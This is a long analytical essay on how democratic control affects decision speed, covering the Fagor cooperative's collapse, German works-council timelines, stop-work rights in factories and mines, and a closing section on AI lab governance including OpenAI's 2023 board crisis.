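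The other cooperatives supported Fagor for years. The group's funds provided €300 million, made up of €174 million in loans, €82 million in capital and €44 million in guarantees. Members of the neighbouring Fagor cooperatives also took pay cuts of about 10%. This support gave Fagor more time, but Arando and Arenaza Bengoa acknowledge that it may have hidden from Fagor's own members how serious the situation was.

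On 13 May 2013 a congress of the Mondragon cooperatives approved a special fund to provide Fagor with another €70 million. The cooperatives could not pay that much at once, so the group's foundation lent Fagor the full sum and the cooperatives agreed to contribute year by year.

Five months later Fagor asked for more. On 16 October the group's General Council, which is separate from Fagor's own governing council, unanimously declined. Fagor entered pre-insolvency proceedings the same day, according to *Fagor Electrodomésticos, in creditors' pre-contest* in Mondragon's magazine, TU Lankide. It then had four months to reach a deal with its creditors, whom it owed €800 million, according to *Major Mondragon Co-operative Faltering* on the cooperative news site GEO. Fagor said it needed €170 million to restructure.

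On 30 October, Mondragon (2013) announced that the General Council had unanimously concluded that Fagor's plan was not viable and that the money would not secure the company's future. Fagor announced on 13 November that it would file for bankruptcy, according to *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy* by NCEO, an American employee-ownership organisation.

The group then organised help for the 1,895 worker-members who had lost their jobs. On 27 December, 44 days after the bankruptcy announcement, an extraordinary assembly of the group's welfare insurer approved better early-retirement benefits and more money for employment aid (TU Lankide, *Lagun-Aro EPSV'S General Assembly agrees to improve early retirement benefits*, 2013). This suggests that large cooperative bodies can vote quickly on a proposal that most of their members support. Three years after the closure, 92% of the former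 members had found other work, at least temporarily, or retired early.

### How much democratic control delayed the response

Basterretxea and his co-authors interviewed 30 people connected with Fagor, including 15 senior executives and six rank-and-file members. They acknowledge the effects of the housing crash but argue that Fagor's democratic bodies delayed or prevented painful decisions.

The refrigerator plant in Mondragon is the clearest example. Managers and members knew for more than a decade that some of Fagor's units were losing money, and the refrigerator business lost €14.5 million in 2004 alone. But about 600 members worked at the plant, and managers assumed the assembly would refuse to close it, so they never held a vote. A former social council member accepted part of the blame, because the social council had pressed the governing council to protect the jobs, knowing it would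 win if the question went to the assembly.

No assembly debated this closure, so meeting records would show almost no decision costs, even though the time to reach a decision was open-ended. Managers at the car-parts maker who expected objections revised their plans before the vote, while those at Fagor dropped the subject. The plant also stayed open by default, so its defenders did not need to win a vote.

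Disputes over pay also caused delay. In 2006 the assembly rejected a proposal to cut the Christmas bonus by a quarter. The chief executive lost the job in the same conflict, and the whole governing council later resigned. Members did not accept a cut to the bonus until 4 November 2008, when they approved one by 1,262 votes to 1,149.

At Fagor, strategic votes and operational decisions were no longer clearly separated. Members voted on their own pay, and managers routinely took their decisions to the social council for approval. Fagor's rules gave that council 40 to 60 members, compared with 12 to 16 in other large Mondragon cooperatives. One manager recalled that the social council could make both the executives and the governing council stop projects. This kind of informal influence led to cleaner air at the car-parts maker, but at Fagor it also protected a loss-making plant.

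Wide consultation also did not prevent expensive mistakes. Interviewees said that most governing council members lacked the knowledge to question managers' strategies. One council member admitted trusting the chief executive on the Brandt purchase without being able to judge it. The assembly then approved the deal by a large majority. Members resisted cuts that affected them directly but gave less scrutiny to this acquisition, whose risks were harder to see.

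Arando and Arenaza Bengoa place most of the blame for Fagor's failure on the market. Appliance production in the European Union fell by an average of 4.8% a year between 2008 and 2012, and conventional manufacturers closed plants too. In the third quarter of 2013, 1,907 Spanish firms filed for bankruptcy, according to The Local's *Manufacturing giant files for bankruptcy* (2013). Ordinary companies also respond too late to change. The commentator Nueno made this point in the Financial Times (2013), comparing Fagor to Kodak and blaming Fagor's management rather than collective ownership.

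The Fagor group did shrink, too, from an average workforce of 10,163 in 2005 to 5,673 in 2012. But even Arando and Arenaza Bengoa describe the restructuring as slow. They report that opposition to deep capacity cuts after the Brandt purchase delayed the savings that were supposed to pay for it. The crash also can't explain why Fagor's share of the Spanish market fell from 24.7% in 2000 to 18.4% in 2007, when the housing boom was still helping sales.

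One manager estimated that Fagor's refrigerator business lost €11 million a year. At that rate, closing it ten years earlier would have saved roughly €110 million, not counting the cost of the closure. That is nearly two-thirds of the €170 million Fagor needed at the end, but only 14% of its total debt. The delay probably used up money that could have helped Fagor survive the slump, but the losses were too small to cause the collapse by themselves.

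Debt was the larger problem, and the cooperative form explains only part of it. Fagor could not raise enough capital from its members, so it borrowed to grow. This is a drawback of cooperative ownership, but it has little to do with how long members take to decide.

Both accounts rely on people with a stake in the explanation. Executives who lost arguments with the assembly have reason to blame it, and a closure that nobody proposed at the time can look obvious in hindsight. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa interviewed three members of Mondragon's human resources department, who helped to manage the aftermath. The social council members' testimony is more persuasive because they were criticising their own conduct. Basterretxea judged, in the University of the Basque Country's *Human resources policies influenced the failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos*, that Fagor's personnel policies were not the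 main cause of the failure but made its problems worse and hampered the rescue. The evidence supports much the same conclusion about Fagor's slow votes.

Fagor had survived an earlier crisis with the same governing bodies. In 1983 the president of its regional group of cooperatives challenged Fagor's management and called for replacing three of the four top managers and every plant manager. Older interviewees told Basterretxea and colleagues that nobody outside Fagor played a similar role in its final years. The firm was also smaller and simpler in the 1980s, so outside supervision may not be the only reason it recovered.

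Some former social council members now think the governing council should make more hard decisions alone. Current Basque law allows a cooperative's bylaws to let the governing council decide on job cuts, and it allows the council to close a main site with two-thirds of the votes cast. On a council of 12, like Fagor's, eight votes would always be enough. But the assembly can still dismiss the council, so council members would have to weigh the losses from keeping a plant open against the anger of the people who work there.

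## Works councils: consultation with legal time limits

Fagor's refrigerator plant stayed open for years partly because nothing forced anyone to decide. German law sets deadlines for some workplace decisions. The employer must consult an elected works council but can go ahead if the council doesn't answer within a few days. Other decisions require the council's agreement and have no deadline, so both rules can apply in the same workplace.

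A works council represents the employees of a workplace. It has rights to information and consultation, and the employer needs its consent on some matters. Unlike Mondragon's governing councils, it can't appoint or dismiss the managers it deals with.

### Powers and working hours

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets employees elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews the evidence on codetermination, the legal sharing of decisions between employers and employee representatives. It cites a 1997 study which found that only about 20% of eligible German workplaces had a council, though these accounted for 75% of the jobs.

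The employer must tell the council in good time about plans for new equipment and working procedures, including any use of AI, and discuss with it how they will affect employees. Section 87 of the Act also gives the council a right of codetermination over 14 matters, such as working hours, leave schedules, performance pay and devices that monitor staff. But the council may not interfere with management by acting alone. It can't order people to stop work, even where an individual worker would have a legal right to leave a dangerous task.

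None of the 14 matters covers releasing or withdrawing a product. A lab in Germany could therefore take a dangerous model offline without waiting for its council's consent under section 87. For the same reason, the council couldn't use section 87 to block a release that endangered the public, so the procedure doesn't reduce the external costs of a bad release.

Councils take up a smaller share of working time than the all-member boards of small cooperatives. In a workplace with 300 employees, staff elect nine council members, and the employer must release one of them from ordinary work full-time. The other eight get as much paid time off as their duties require. If each of them spends three hours a week on council work for 45 weeks, the whole council uses about 3,080 hours a year, or 0.5% of the workforce's time. In the median American worker cooperative, meetings alone took 1.1% of each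 member's time. The share for councils falls in large workplaces, since an employer with 10,000 staff must release only 12 people full-time, or 0.12% of the workforce.

A council can also meet quickly. Its chair must call a meeting if the employer or a quarter of the members ask for one. Half the members make a quorum, and a majority of those present can decide. In the 300-person workplace, five members could meet on the day a request arrives, and three of them could decide the matter.

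Ordinary employees may have to wait much longer. An employee who wants the council to discuss something needs the support of 5% of the workforce (15 people out of 300), and the council then has up to two months to put it on an agenda. An engineer with a worrying test result therefore has no right to bring it to the council almost at once, as the employer can with an urgent plan. A council member could shorten the wait by raising the matter personally.

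### A week to object

Section 99 covers hiring, transfers and pay grading in companies with more than 20 employees. The employer must notify the council in advance, supply the relevant documents and get its consent. The council can refuse only on certain grounds, for example that the decision would break a law or safety regulation, or would harm an employee without good reason. To refuse, it must give its reasons in writing within a week. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having agreed.

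The one-week period ends at the close of the same weekday in the following week, according to Krause (2012) in *Kollektives Arbeitsrecht III*, a set of German lecture notes on labour law. If notice arrives on a Monday morning, the council has until the end of the following Monday, and the employer can act on Tuesday. In the hospital example, waiting out such a deadline would take all seven days available for the decision.

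The rule removes one incentive to delay, because a council that doesn't answer a transfer request in time loses its chance to object. But if the council refuses in time, the employer has to ask a labour court for a ruling that replaces the council's consent. Section 99 sets no deadline for the court, so a council with a valid objection can still cause a long delay.

Section 102 sets a different rule for dismissals. The employer must consult the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without consultation is void. The council has a week to respond to an ordinary dismissal and at most three days to respond to a summary dismissal (one without notice). Silence counts as consent only for an ordinary dismissal. This makes little difference to the timing, because the employer has to hear the council but doesn't need its agreement.

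German works councils can't delay a dismissal decision for long, and section 102 lets the employer give notice even if the council objects. Jäger and colleagues therefore overstate the councils' power when they describe them as able to veto unwarranted dismissals unless the employer wins in court. However, if the council objected to an ordinary dismissal on one of the listed grounds and the employee sues, the employee can ask to stay in the job after the notice period until the case is over, although a court can release the employer from this duty.

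### Acting before the council answers

Section 100 covers staffing changes that can't wait a week. If the facts make a transfer or new appointment urgent, the employer may go ahead provisionally before the council has responded or after it has refused. The employer must inform the council immediately, and the council must object immediately if it disputes the urgency. If the council objects, the employer can keep the provisional change in place only by applying to the labour court within three days, both for a ruling that replaces the council's consent and for confirmation that the matter was urgent.

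The change stays in force while the case is pending. If the court finally refuses to replace the council's consent, or finds that the matter was obviously not urgent, the change must end within two weeks of the ruling taking effect. The employer can therefore act quickly, but must bring and win a case to keep the change.

An employer that defies a final order to reverse a staffing change faces a fine of up to €250 a day, or at most €91,250 over a full year. That would matter to a small engineering firm but not to a company whose model earns millions a day. A rich company has other reasons to obey a court, but a lab that copied this procedure into its own rules would need a stronger sanction.

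The same procedure could work for safety responses. A lab might let a safety lead withdraw a model at once, provided the lead brought the case to a staff committee within three days. The procedure is much less suitable for releases. Acting first makes sense for steps that are easy to undo, such as transferring an engineer to another team, but a company can't take back model files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

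Section 100 also lets the employer decide first whether a measure is urgent. This causes few problems when the measure only affects who works in which team. If the same managers could declare a product launch urgent, they would have an obvious reason to do so whenever a competitor was about to launch.

### Consent without a deadline

Monitoring software comes under section 87, which has no one-week limit, no rule that silence means consent and no emergency clause like section 100. If the employer and the council can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chair together. If they can't agree on a chair or the size of the committee, the labour court decides.

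The committee can't stay deadlocked. The chair doesn't vote at first, but if the members tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. One side can't block a decision by refusing to appoint members or staying away, because the chair and whoever attends can decide without them. The committee's decision has the same force as an agreement between the two sides. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

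The Act requires the committee to act "without delay" but sets no deadline in days. There is also no fixed limit on the time it takes to negotiate, agree on a chair and schedule a hearing. The new software stays off until the process ends. This default protects employees from surveillance they haven't accepted, but it also protects any thief the software is meant to catch.

The employer and the council can shorten the process in advance. They can set up a standing conciliation committee, so that they don't have to find a chair during a crisis. They can also sign a works agreement, binding on both sides, that lists which events would allow the company to switch on extra monitoring. Such an agreement is easier to negotiate before anyone is under suspicion, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect.

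Two provisions in the Act could also save time at an AI company. When a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the Act treats an expert as necessary, so the two sides only have to agree on the details of the appointment. The council's right under section 87 applies only where legislation or a collective agreement hasn't already settled the matter. If a law required labs to record who opens their model files, the council would have no say over whether to keep records, though it might still negotiate details that the law left open.

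### One theft, four timetables

Suppose an AI lab in Germany with 300 employees discovers on a Monday morning, day 0, that somebody is copying the files of an unreleased model. The copying will finish on day 10. Management wants to move a security engineer from another team to the investigation for two months, and to install software that records which employees open the files. These details and the timetable for conciliation are invented.

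The engineer's move counts as a transfer because it will last more than a month. The lab notifies the council on Monday, as section 99 requires. If the council agrees the same day, the engineer can start at once. If it says nothing, the engineer can start on Tuesday of the following week, day 8, which leaves two days to stop the theft.

Under section 100, the engineer starts on day 0. If the council disputes the urgency on Tuesday, the lab has until Friday to apply to the labour court, and the engineer keeps working in the meantime. The lab might avoid this procedure by borrowing the engineer for three weeks, because a move that short isn't a transfer unless it substantially changes the engineer's working conditions.

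The software could also start on day 0 if the council agreed immediately. But suppose the council worries that managers will use the records to judge how hard people work. The two sides negotiate for 14 days, take 21 days to find a chair and appoint members, and need another 14 days for the hearing and decision. The software starts on day 49, more than five weeks after the thief has finished. A standing committee would remove the 21 days spent on appointments, but the software would still start on day 28, which is far too late. A works agreement signed the year before could have allowed it to start on day 0.

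If the lab already knows on Monday who the thief is, it can consult the council that day about a summary dismissal. The council's three days end on Thursday night, so the lab can dismiss the person on Friday, day 4.

| Measure | If the council agrees at once | If the council is silent | If the council objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (section 99) | Day 0 | Day 8 | When a court rules for the employer |
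| Urgent transfer (section 100) | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0, with a court application within three days |
| Summary dismissal (section 102) | Day 0 | Day 4 | As soon as the council has replied |
| Monitoring software (section 87) | Day 0 | No fixed date | Day 49 on the invented timetable |

The lab could probably block all access to the files on Monday morning without waiting for the council, because locking a file doesn't monitor anybody. This would also stop legitimate work on the model, but it would give the lab time to negotiate about the software. When a council is slow to consent, a company may do better to restrict access to its systems first and introduce employee monitoring later.

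The example is unfavourable to section 87 because the disputed measure is a safety response. If managers wanted the software only to rank employees by output, seven weeks of negotiation would harm no one outside the firm and might prevent a bad decision. The law treats both uses alike because it sorts decisions by subject, such as monitoring or transfers, regardless of how quickly the danger is growing.

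### What managers say about delay

Eurofound's *European Company Survey 2019* (2020), by the EU agency for research on working conditions, found that 32% of managers thought involving employees in changes delayed those changes to a moderate or great extent, including 6% who reported delay to a great extent. Another 27% reported no delay at all. 70% of managers thought involving employees gave the workplace a competitive advantage to a moderate or great extent.

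These answers concern direct involvement, such as staff meetings and suggestion schemes, so they aren't evidence about works councils. They also concern delay in carrying out changes, which may come after the decision. Opinions varied widely by country, with 53% of managers in Cyprus reporting moderate or great delay, compared with 9% in Finland.

Managers reported more delay where employees had more influence. Eurofound sorted workplaces into four types. The last two columns of the table show the share of managers in each type who reported delay or a competitive advantage to a moderate or great extent.

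| Type of workplace | Share of workplaces | Delay | Competitive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular involvement, high influence | 31% | 39% | 93% |
| Irregular involvement, moderate influence | 37% | 42% | 79% |
| Regular meetings, limited influence | 19% | 18% | 43% |
| Few channels, little influence | 13% | 14% | 28% |

Eurofound sorted the workplaces partly by managers' opinions, so part of the pattern comes from the method. The pattern therefore does not establish that influence causes both the delay and the advantage. Managers whose staff have no influence may also report little delay because they rarely ask anyone. The small difference between the first two rows gives some reason to doubt that regular consultation is slower than occasional consultation, even when employees have more influence.

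The survey included 21,869 managers, all in workplaces with at least ten employees, according to Eurofound's methods page, *European Company Surveys (ECS)*. However, only about a third of the managers who agreed to take part finished the online questionnaire, and those who did may have been more interested in employee involvement than the rest.

An earlier survey did ask about representatives. *European Company Survey 2009* (Riedmann, van Gyes and colleagues, 2010) reports that 30% of managers in workplaces with employee representatives said involving them considerably delayed important management decisions. In the same group, 70% thought the representatives helped improve performance, and the same share thought consulting them made staff more committed to carrying out changes. About 60% said they would rather consult employees directly. That preference was weakest in Germany, Greece and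 Austria. Germany and Austria are two of the few countries where works councils have strong legal rights.

The similar figures for 2009 (30%) and 2019 (32%) don't show that representatives and direct involvement cause equal delay. The 2009 question was about "considerable" delay to important decisions, and it covered works councils, union delegations and other bodies across Europe, in both public and private workplaces. The 2019 questions about representatives dealt with matters such as trust, influence and how constructive they were, rather than delay. Neither survey measured how many days a decision took, so a manager who waited three days and one who waited three months could have given the same answer.

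In the 2019 survey, 16% of employee representatives met senior management more than once a month, 33% met them monthly, and 51% met them less often or never. Without an extra meeting, a warning raised through representatives would often wait weeks to be heard.

### Effects on firms

Jäger and colleagues found no sign that codetermination hurts firms' performance, which should suffer if codetermination seriously slowed them down. They gave most weight to studies of legal changes that affected some firms but not similar ones. Such studies are closer to experiments than comparisons of firms with and without works councils, because employees tend to set up councils in larger and older firms, and when their jobs are at risk.

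One such study used a German reform of 1994, after which newly founded shareholder corporations no longer had to give employees a minority of seats on their supervisory boards. Firms still under the old rule were slightly more productive than the new ones, and their revenue was no lower. In Finland, a right to board representation introduced in 1990 slightly improved firms' survival and productivity. Another Finnish reform, in 2008, extended shop-floor representation to firms with 20 to 30 employees and had no measurable effect on their performance. Jäger and colleagues conclude that codetermination has zero or small positive effects on firms.

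The strongest studies, however, examine board seats and Finnish shop-floor representatives, who have no right to make decisions jointly with the employer. Research on German works councils mostly compares workplaces with and without one, and its results are mixed. So no strong study in the review isolates the effect of a consent rule like section 87, where the delay is likely to be longest.

Jäger and colleagues also infer that slow or gridlocked decision-making does not harm the performance of codetermined firms. This is a reasonable inference about ordinary business results, but decisions could still take longer. Consultation might add a month to a decision but catch an expensive mistake, leaving output unchanged. Average results could also hide one disastrous delay, as they could in a cooperative.

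The comparison firms consulted employees too. In a 2013 survey that the review cites, just under half of managers in workplaces without formal representation said employees had been directly involved in the most important recent decision. In workplaces with representatives, 60% of managers said the representatives had been involved. The studies therefore compare formal consultation with a good deal of informal consultation, so they can't show how much faster a firm would decide if its managers consulted nobody.

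The review's first explanation for the small effects is that the laws give workers little authority. Employee representatives usually hold a minority of board seats, so united shareholders can outvote them, and most shop-floor bodies have only rights to information and consultation. Fewer than 5% of Finnish worker representatives thought they could affect strategic decisions. Representatives elsewhere said management usually presented its strategy to them after deciding on it.

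If that explanation is right, the finding is a poor guide to how giving employees a binding vote would affect a firm. In Schwartz's terms, these employees have a voice but not much say. The evidence reasonably suggests that a lab can consult its staff without ruining the business. But hardly any of the firms in these studies had anything like a staff veto over releases or shutdowns, so a lab can't assume that a veto would do as little harm.

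Managers' opinions suggest that decision costs may rise with workers' power. In a survey that Jäger and colleagues cite, 57% of managers in German firms where employees held a third of the board seats saw codetermination as an advantage, and 19% saw it as a disadvantage. In larger firms, where employees hold half the seats but shareholders keep the deciding vote in a tie, 34% saw an advantage and 38% a disadvantage. The larger firms may differ in other ways, and managers may dislike losing power even when decisions are no slower.

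## Workers' power to stop dangerous work

Giving workers more power can speed decisions up. If one person may halt a dangerous activity without a vote, the decision takes only as long as that person needs to act, and everyone else can argue afterwards. The risk is that one person's decision binds everyone else, as in Buchanan and Tullock's example of a town where any resident could order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense. A power to stop work therefore needs to come with a quick way to end a mistaken stop.

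### Toyota's line-stop system

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a rope or presses a button. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's description of what happens next. A signboard lamp shows which station needs help, and a supervisor hurries there. The line keeps moving to a fixed position at the end of the work cycle and stops there only if the problem remains. This gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the stations in step with each other if the line does stop.

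Toyota's line is set to stop perhaps 5 to 30 seconds after a worker pulls the cord, according to Liker and Meier's guidebook to the company's methods, summarised by Lean Blog (2026). If the team leader helps to correct the problem and pulls the cord again within that time, the line never stops. Most problems are resolved this way. If the line does stop, Toyota says that work resumes only when the problem is resolved. Usually only one segment stops, because buffers between the segments let the others carry on (Lean Blog, 2024).

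Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report of about 2,000 cord pulls a week at one Toyota plant. If each pull had halted the whole plant for one minute, the plant would have lost about 33 hours of production a week. Toyota can tolerate so many pulls because each one first calls for help and stops production only if that help fails.

Toyota's system also puts the burden of acting quickly on management, because the line stops if the team leader doesn't respond in time. Under section 99 of the German Works Constitution Act, by contrast, an employer can go ahead if the works council doesn't answer in time.

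### The right to leave danger

Labour law gives workers the cruder power to leave dangerous work. The ILO's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981), a treaty of the UN's labour agency, binds only the countries that ratify it. Those countries must protect workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation they reasonably believe to be an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Workers must also report such a situation to their immediate supervisor at once.

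The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), usually cited as Directive 89/391, requires employers to enable workers to stop work or leave immediately when there is serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Employers may not put workers at a disadvantage for leaving. The directive gives less protection than the convention to a worker who makes an honest mistake, because it refers to the danger itself and not to what the worker reasonably believed, though national law may fill that gap.

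The directive goes further than the convention when a worker can't reach the immediate superior. Workers must then be able to take appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others, as far as their knowledge and equipment allow. They keep their protection unless they acted carelessly or negligently. A technician alone on a night shift could shut down a machine that threatens a visitor without first finding somebody to authorise it.

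Walking away from dangerous work protects the worker but doesn't always end the danger. A miner who leaves an unstable tunnel is safe, but a chemical reactor may become more dangerous if its operators leave it running. The power to stop an activity is useful for safety only if somebody has worked out beforehand how to stop it safely.

### Who decides when work resumes

A single worker can stop working but usually can't decide that everyone should resume. The ILO convention bars employers from requiring workers to return while a serious and imminent danger continues. The directive contains a similar ban, except in duly substantiated exceptional cases. It also lets workers appeal to the safety authority if they consider the employer's measures inadequate. Neither text specifies who settles a disagreement about whether the danger is over, or how quickly it must be settled.

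*Arbetsmiljölag (1977:1160)* (1977), Sweden's work environment act, requires workplaces with five or more regular employees to have a safety representative, whom a local union normally appoints. If work poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health and the employer doesn't remedy it at once, the representative may suspend the work until the national safety authority decides. Under the act, the representative isn't liable for any resulting loss.

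According to *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, a guide from the safety authority Arbetsmiljöverket, an employer who accepts that the danger exists then fixes the problem, and work resumes when the representative agrees that it is safe. An employer who disagrees calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same or the following day and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority then either prohibits the work or lets it resume immediately. Either side has three weeks to appeal to a court.

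One person can therefore stop work, but restarting it requires either agreement from both sides or a decision by an outside inspector. This arrangement makes sense when losing a few hours of work does much less harm than an accident. The inspector's power to decide also removes the main reason to stall, since a representative can block a restart only until the inspector rules.

A review this fast requires available inspectors. Arbetsmiljöverket must inspect after certain events, including a contested stop, according to its 2025 annual report. The authority carried out 28,531 inspections that year, about 110 for each full-time inspector, at an average cost of 10,183 kronor each. Mandatory inspections take more work than others, so settling a contested stop probably costs more than this average.

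### Injuries and deaths

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) offers some of the best evidence on whether workers' power to stop dangerous work makes work safer. It compares union and non-union mines among 2,645 underground American coal mines active at some point between 1993 and 2010. At unionised mines, workers' safety committees inspect the mine, accompany government inspectors, train miners and, in extreme cases, shut down hazardous sections.

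After adjusting for mine size, age, productivity, location and other differences, Morantz found about 24% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, at union mines (95% confidence interval 14–32%) and about 65% fewer deaths (29–83%). The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare, with 75 at union mines and 278 at non-union mines over the whole period.

Union mines nevertheless reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds, including strains from repeated movements. Morantz suspects that reporting explains the difference, since non-union miners may fear reprisals and minor injuries are easy to leave out of the records. Deaths, by contrast, are almost impossible to hide. Total injury counts would therefore have made the union mines look more dangerous.

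This comparison doesn't prove that unions caused the difference. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. But Morantz had no mine-level data on the miners' age, experience or pay, and differences in these could bias the estimate in either direction. In the 164 mines that changed union status, traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower under a union, a difference that was not statistically significant, although deaths were still 62% lower. Morantz gives this test little weight because more than half of these mines had a major disruption, such as a long closure or a new owner, around the time of the change.

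Committees already had the power to shut sections in the 1980s, but studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no safety benefit from unions. In Morantz's data, the gap in traumatic injuries was small and not statistically significant until the late 1990s, then exceeded 30%. Morantz favors the explanation that the union needed years to train members to use their rights effectively. If so, a lab or factory that simply announces a right to stop work should expect little safety benefit at first.

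Research on joint committees, where workers and managers discuss safety, is less encouraging. Pennsylvania gives firms a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified committee. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) evaluated the scheme with data from 1996 to 2006. Injury rates fell no faster in firms with certified committees than in firms without them, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Safety committees see mixed success*. Some firms may have set up a committee mainly for the discount.

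A committee's membership may matter too. A 2008 study found lower injury and illness rates where hourly workers outnumbered managers on the committee, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Effective safety committees*, though safer employers may simply be more willing to give workers a majority. The Government of Canada's *Research summary* (2025) describes a survey of 233 committee members, most of whom called their own committee very effective. This is weak evidence because the researchers didn't compare these self-ratings with injury records.

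### Effects on response time

None of these studies measured how quickly anybody stopped dangerous work, and injury records alone can't show whether workers stopped sooner or faced fewer hazards. Suppose a mine has 100 hazards a year and 10 of them injure someone. Injuries would fall to five if training halved the number of hazards, or if miners stopped work sooner and so halved the share of hazards that injure someone.

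Stop-work powers are only one of several possible explanations for Morantz's results. They are also only one possible explanation for the findings of the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, whose study found fewer claims for lost working time at unionised firms. Ocean Publishing's *Study shows union firms have lower lost time claim rates* quotes the study's co-leader, Robson, who suggested that unions may empower workers to refuse unsafe work but said the study wasn't designed to identify the reasons for the difference.

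The direct evidence on speed consists of descriptions of how the procedures normally work. Toyota's 5 to 30 seconds is the time between a worker pulling the cord and the line stopping, and the Swedish inspection affects only how soon work restarts. Neither includes the time workers spend deciding whether a problem is serious enough to mention. That hesitation could easily be the longest part of the response, and a right to stop work shortens it only if workers feel free to use that right.

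### The cost of false alarms

Employers' most obvious objection is that workers will stop work when there is no danger. Requiring a supervisor's approval prevents many of these stoppages, but it also delays or blocks some justified ones.

Suppose workers at a factory notice 200 possible hazards a year, of which one is real. An hour of stopped work costs $2,000 and a missed hazard costs $5 million. A supervisor who must approve each stop rejects 90% of the false alarms, but has a 20% chance of rejecting the stop for the real hazard or approving it too late. The table uses these invented figures to show the expected annual cost, including lost output.

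| Who can stop work | Expected harm | Total cost with five-hour stops | Total cost with one-hour stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Supervisor | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1 million |
| Any worker | None | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Any worker, but half the warnings go unspoken | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $2.7 million |

The employers have a point if stops last five hours, because the factory then does better to require the supervisor's approval, but with one-hour stops it does better to let anyone stop work. The factory could therefore afford to let anyone stop work if it sent someone to check each alarm quickly, much as Toyota does. Even with five-hour stops, letting anyone stop work is cheaper if a missed hazard would cost more than about $9 million.

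The figures also support taking more care over restarting. Each alarm has a 1 in 200 chance of being real, so restarting at once has an expected cost of $25,000. An hour's inspection costs $2,000, which is worthwhile if the inspector would catch at least 8% of real hazards.

### Fear and hidden hazards

In the last row of the table, silence costs the factory far more than false alarms do. Workers at Ford's truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cord about twice a week, while those at the Toyota plant pulled theirs 2,000 times a week. The news report quoted in Lean Blog (2007) attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Ford had copied much more than the equipment, since it had consulted former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and had trained team leaders to respond to the cord. The plants may have differed in size and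 number of faults, but that could hardly explain a thousandfold gap.

Legal protection helps, though it may not reassure a safety representative who expects a quiet reprisal. Swedish law bars employers from giving safety representatives worse working conditions because of their role. Workers idled by a stop also keep full pay if the representative had good grounds for it, according to *Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, a guide from LO, Sweden's largest union confederation. This spares the representative some pressure from colleagues, unless the grounds turn out to be poor.

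Even so, fear of falling out with managers, insecure jobs and lack of time put people off becoming safety representatives, according to union participants in focus groups for Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report on recruiting representatives. Sweden still has about 96,000 representatives, but the number in LO's unions fell by 15% between 2012 and 2020. Nobody can use this power in a workplace that has no representative.

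Workers also can't stop a hazard they don't notice. The workers at Mondragon's car-parts maker could feel the aluminium vapours, but a colourless, odourless gas might have given them no reason to complain. Automatic sensors can detect some hazards that workers miss. On Toyota-style signboards, a sensor can raise the same alarm as a worker, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute, which teaches these methods.

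These legal rights are also limited because they mostly protect people at the workplace. An engineer who believes that a released AI model is helping criminals break into hospitals is in no personal danger, so the ILO convention gives that engineer no right to withdraw the model. The directive has a clause on danger to other people, but it applies only while the engineer cannot reach their immediate superior.

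## Halts, board decisions and staff action at AI labs

Stop-work laws give that engineer little power, so each AI lab decides for itself who can halt a model and whom to ask first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such decisions urgently, and enough dates are public to separate how long people took to decide from how long they were unaware of a problem.

### A dismissal without consultation

On Friday 17 November 2023, around midday in San Francisco, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors, Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, took no part. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, so the directors didn't need the investors' approval. The four did not consult the staff. They told Mira Murati, their choice of interim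 chief executive, the night before, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, just before the announcement.

Brockman quit the day the board dismissed Altman, and three senior researchers followed. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Hours later Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Late on Tuesday, about four and a half days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat.

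Leaving out the staff saved very little working time. An hour's discussion with every employee would have used 770 hours. If the crisis took up two working days for each of them, which is only a guess, it used 12,320 hours, or 16 times as many. The directors also failed to get what they wanted, and three of them lost the power to try again. Removing a chief executive works only if people will work for the replacement, so the directors decided quickly but could not carry their decision through.

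The directors had a reason for secrecy. Toner said in a 2024 interview that they expected Altman to do everything possible to undermine them if word got out, and nobody can consult 770 people in secret. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. The directors had not expected the upheaval that followed. They could have talked privately with a few senior managers, who might have warned them, though this would have taken a few days and carried some risk of a leak.

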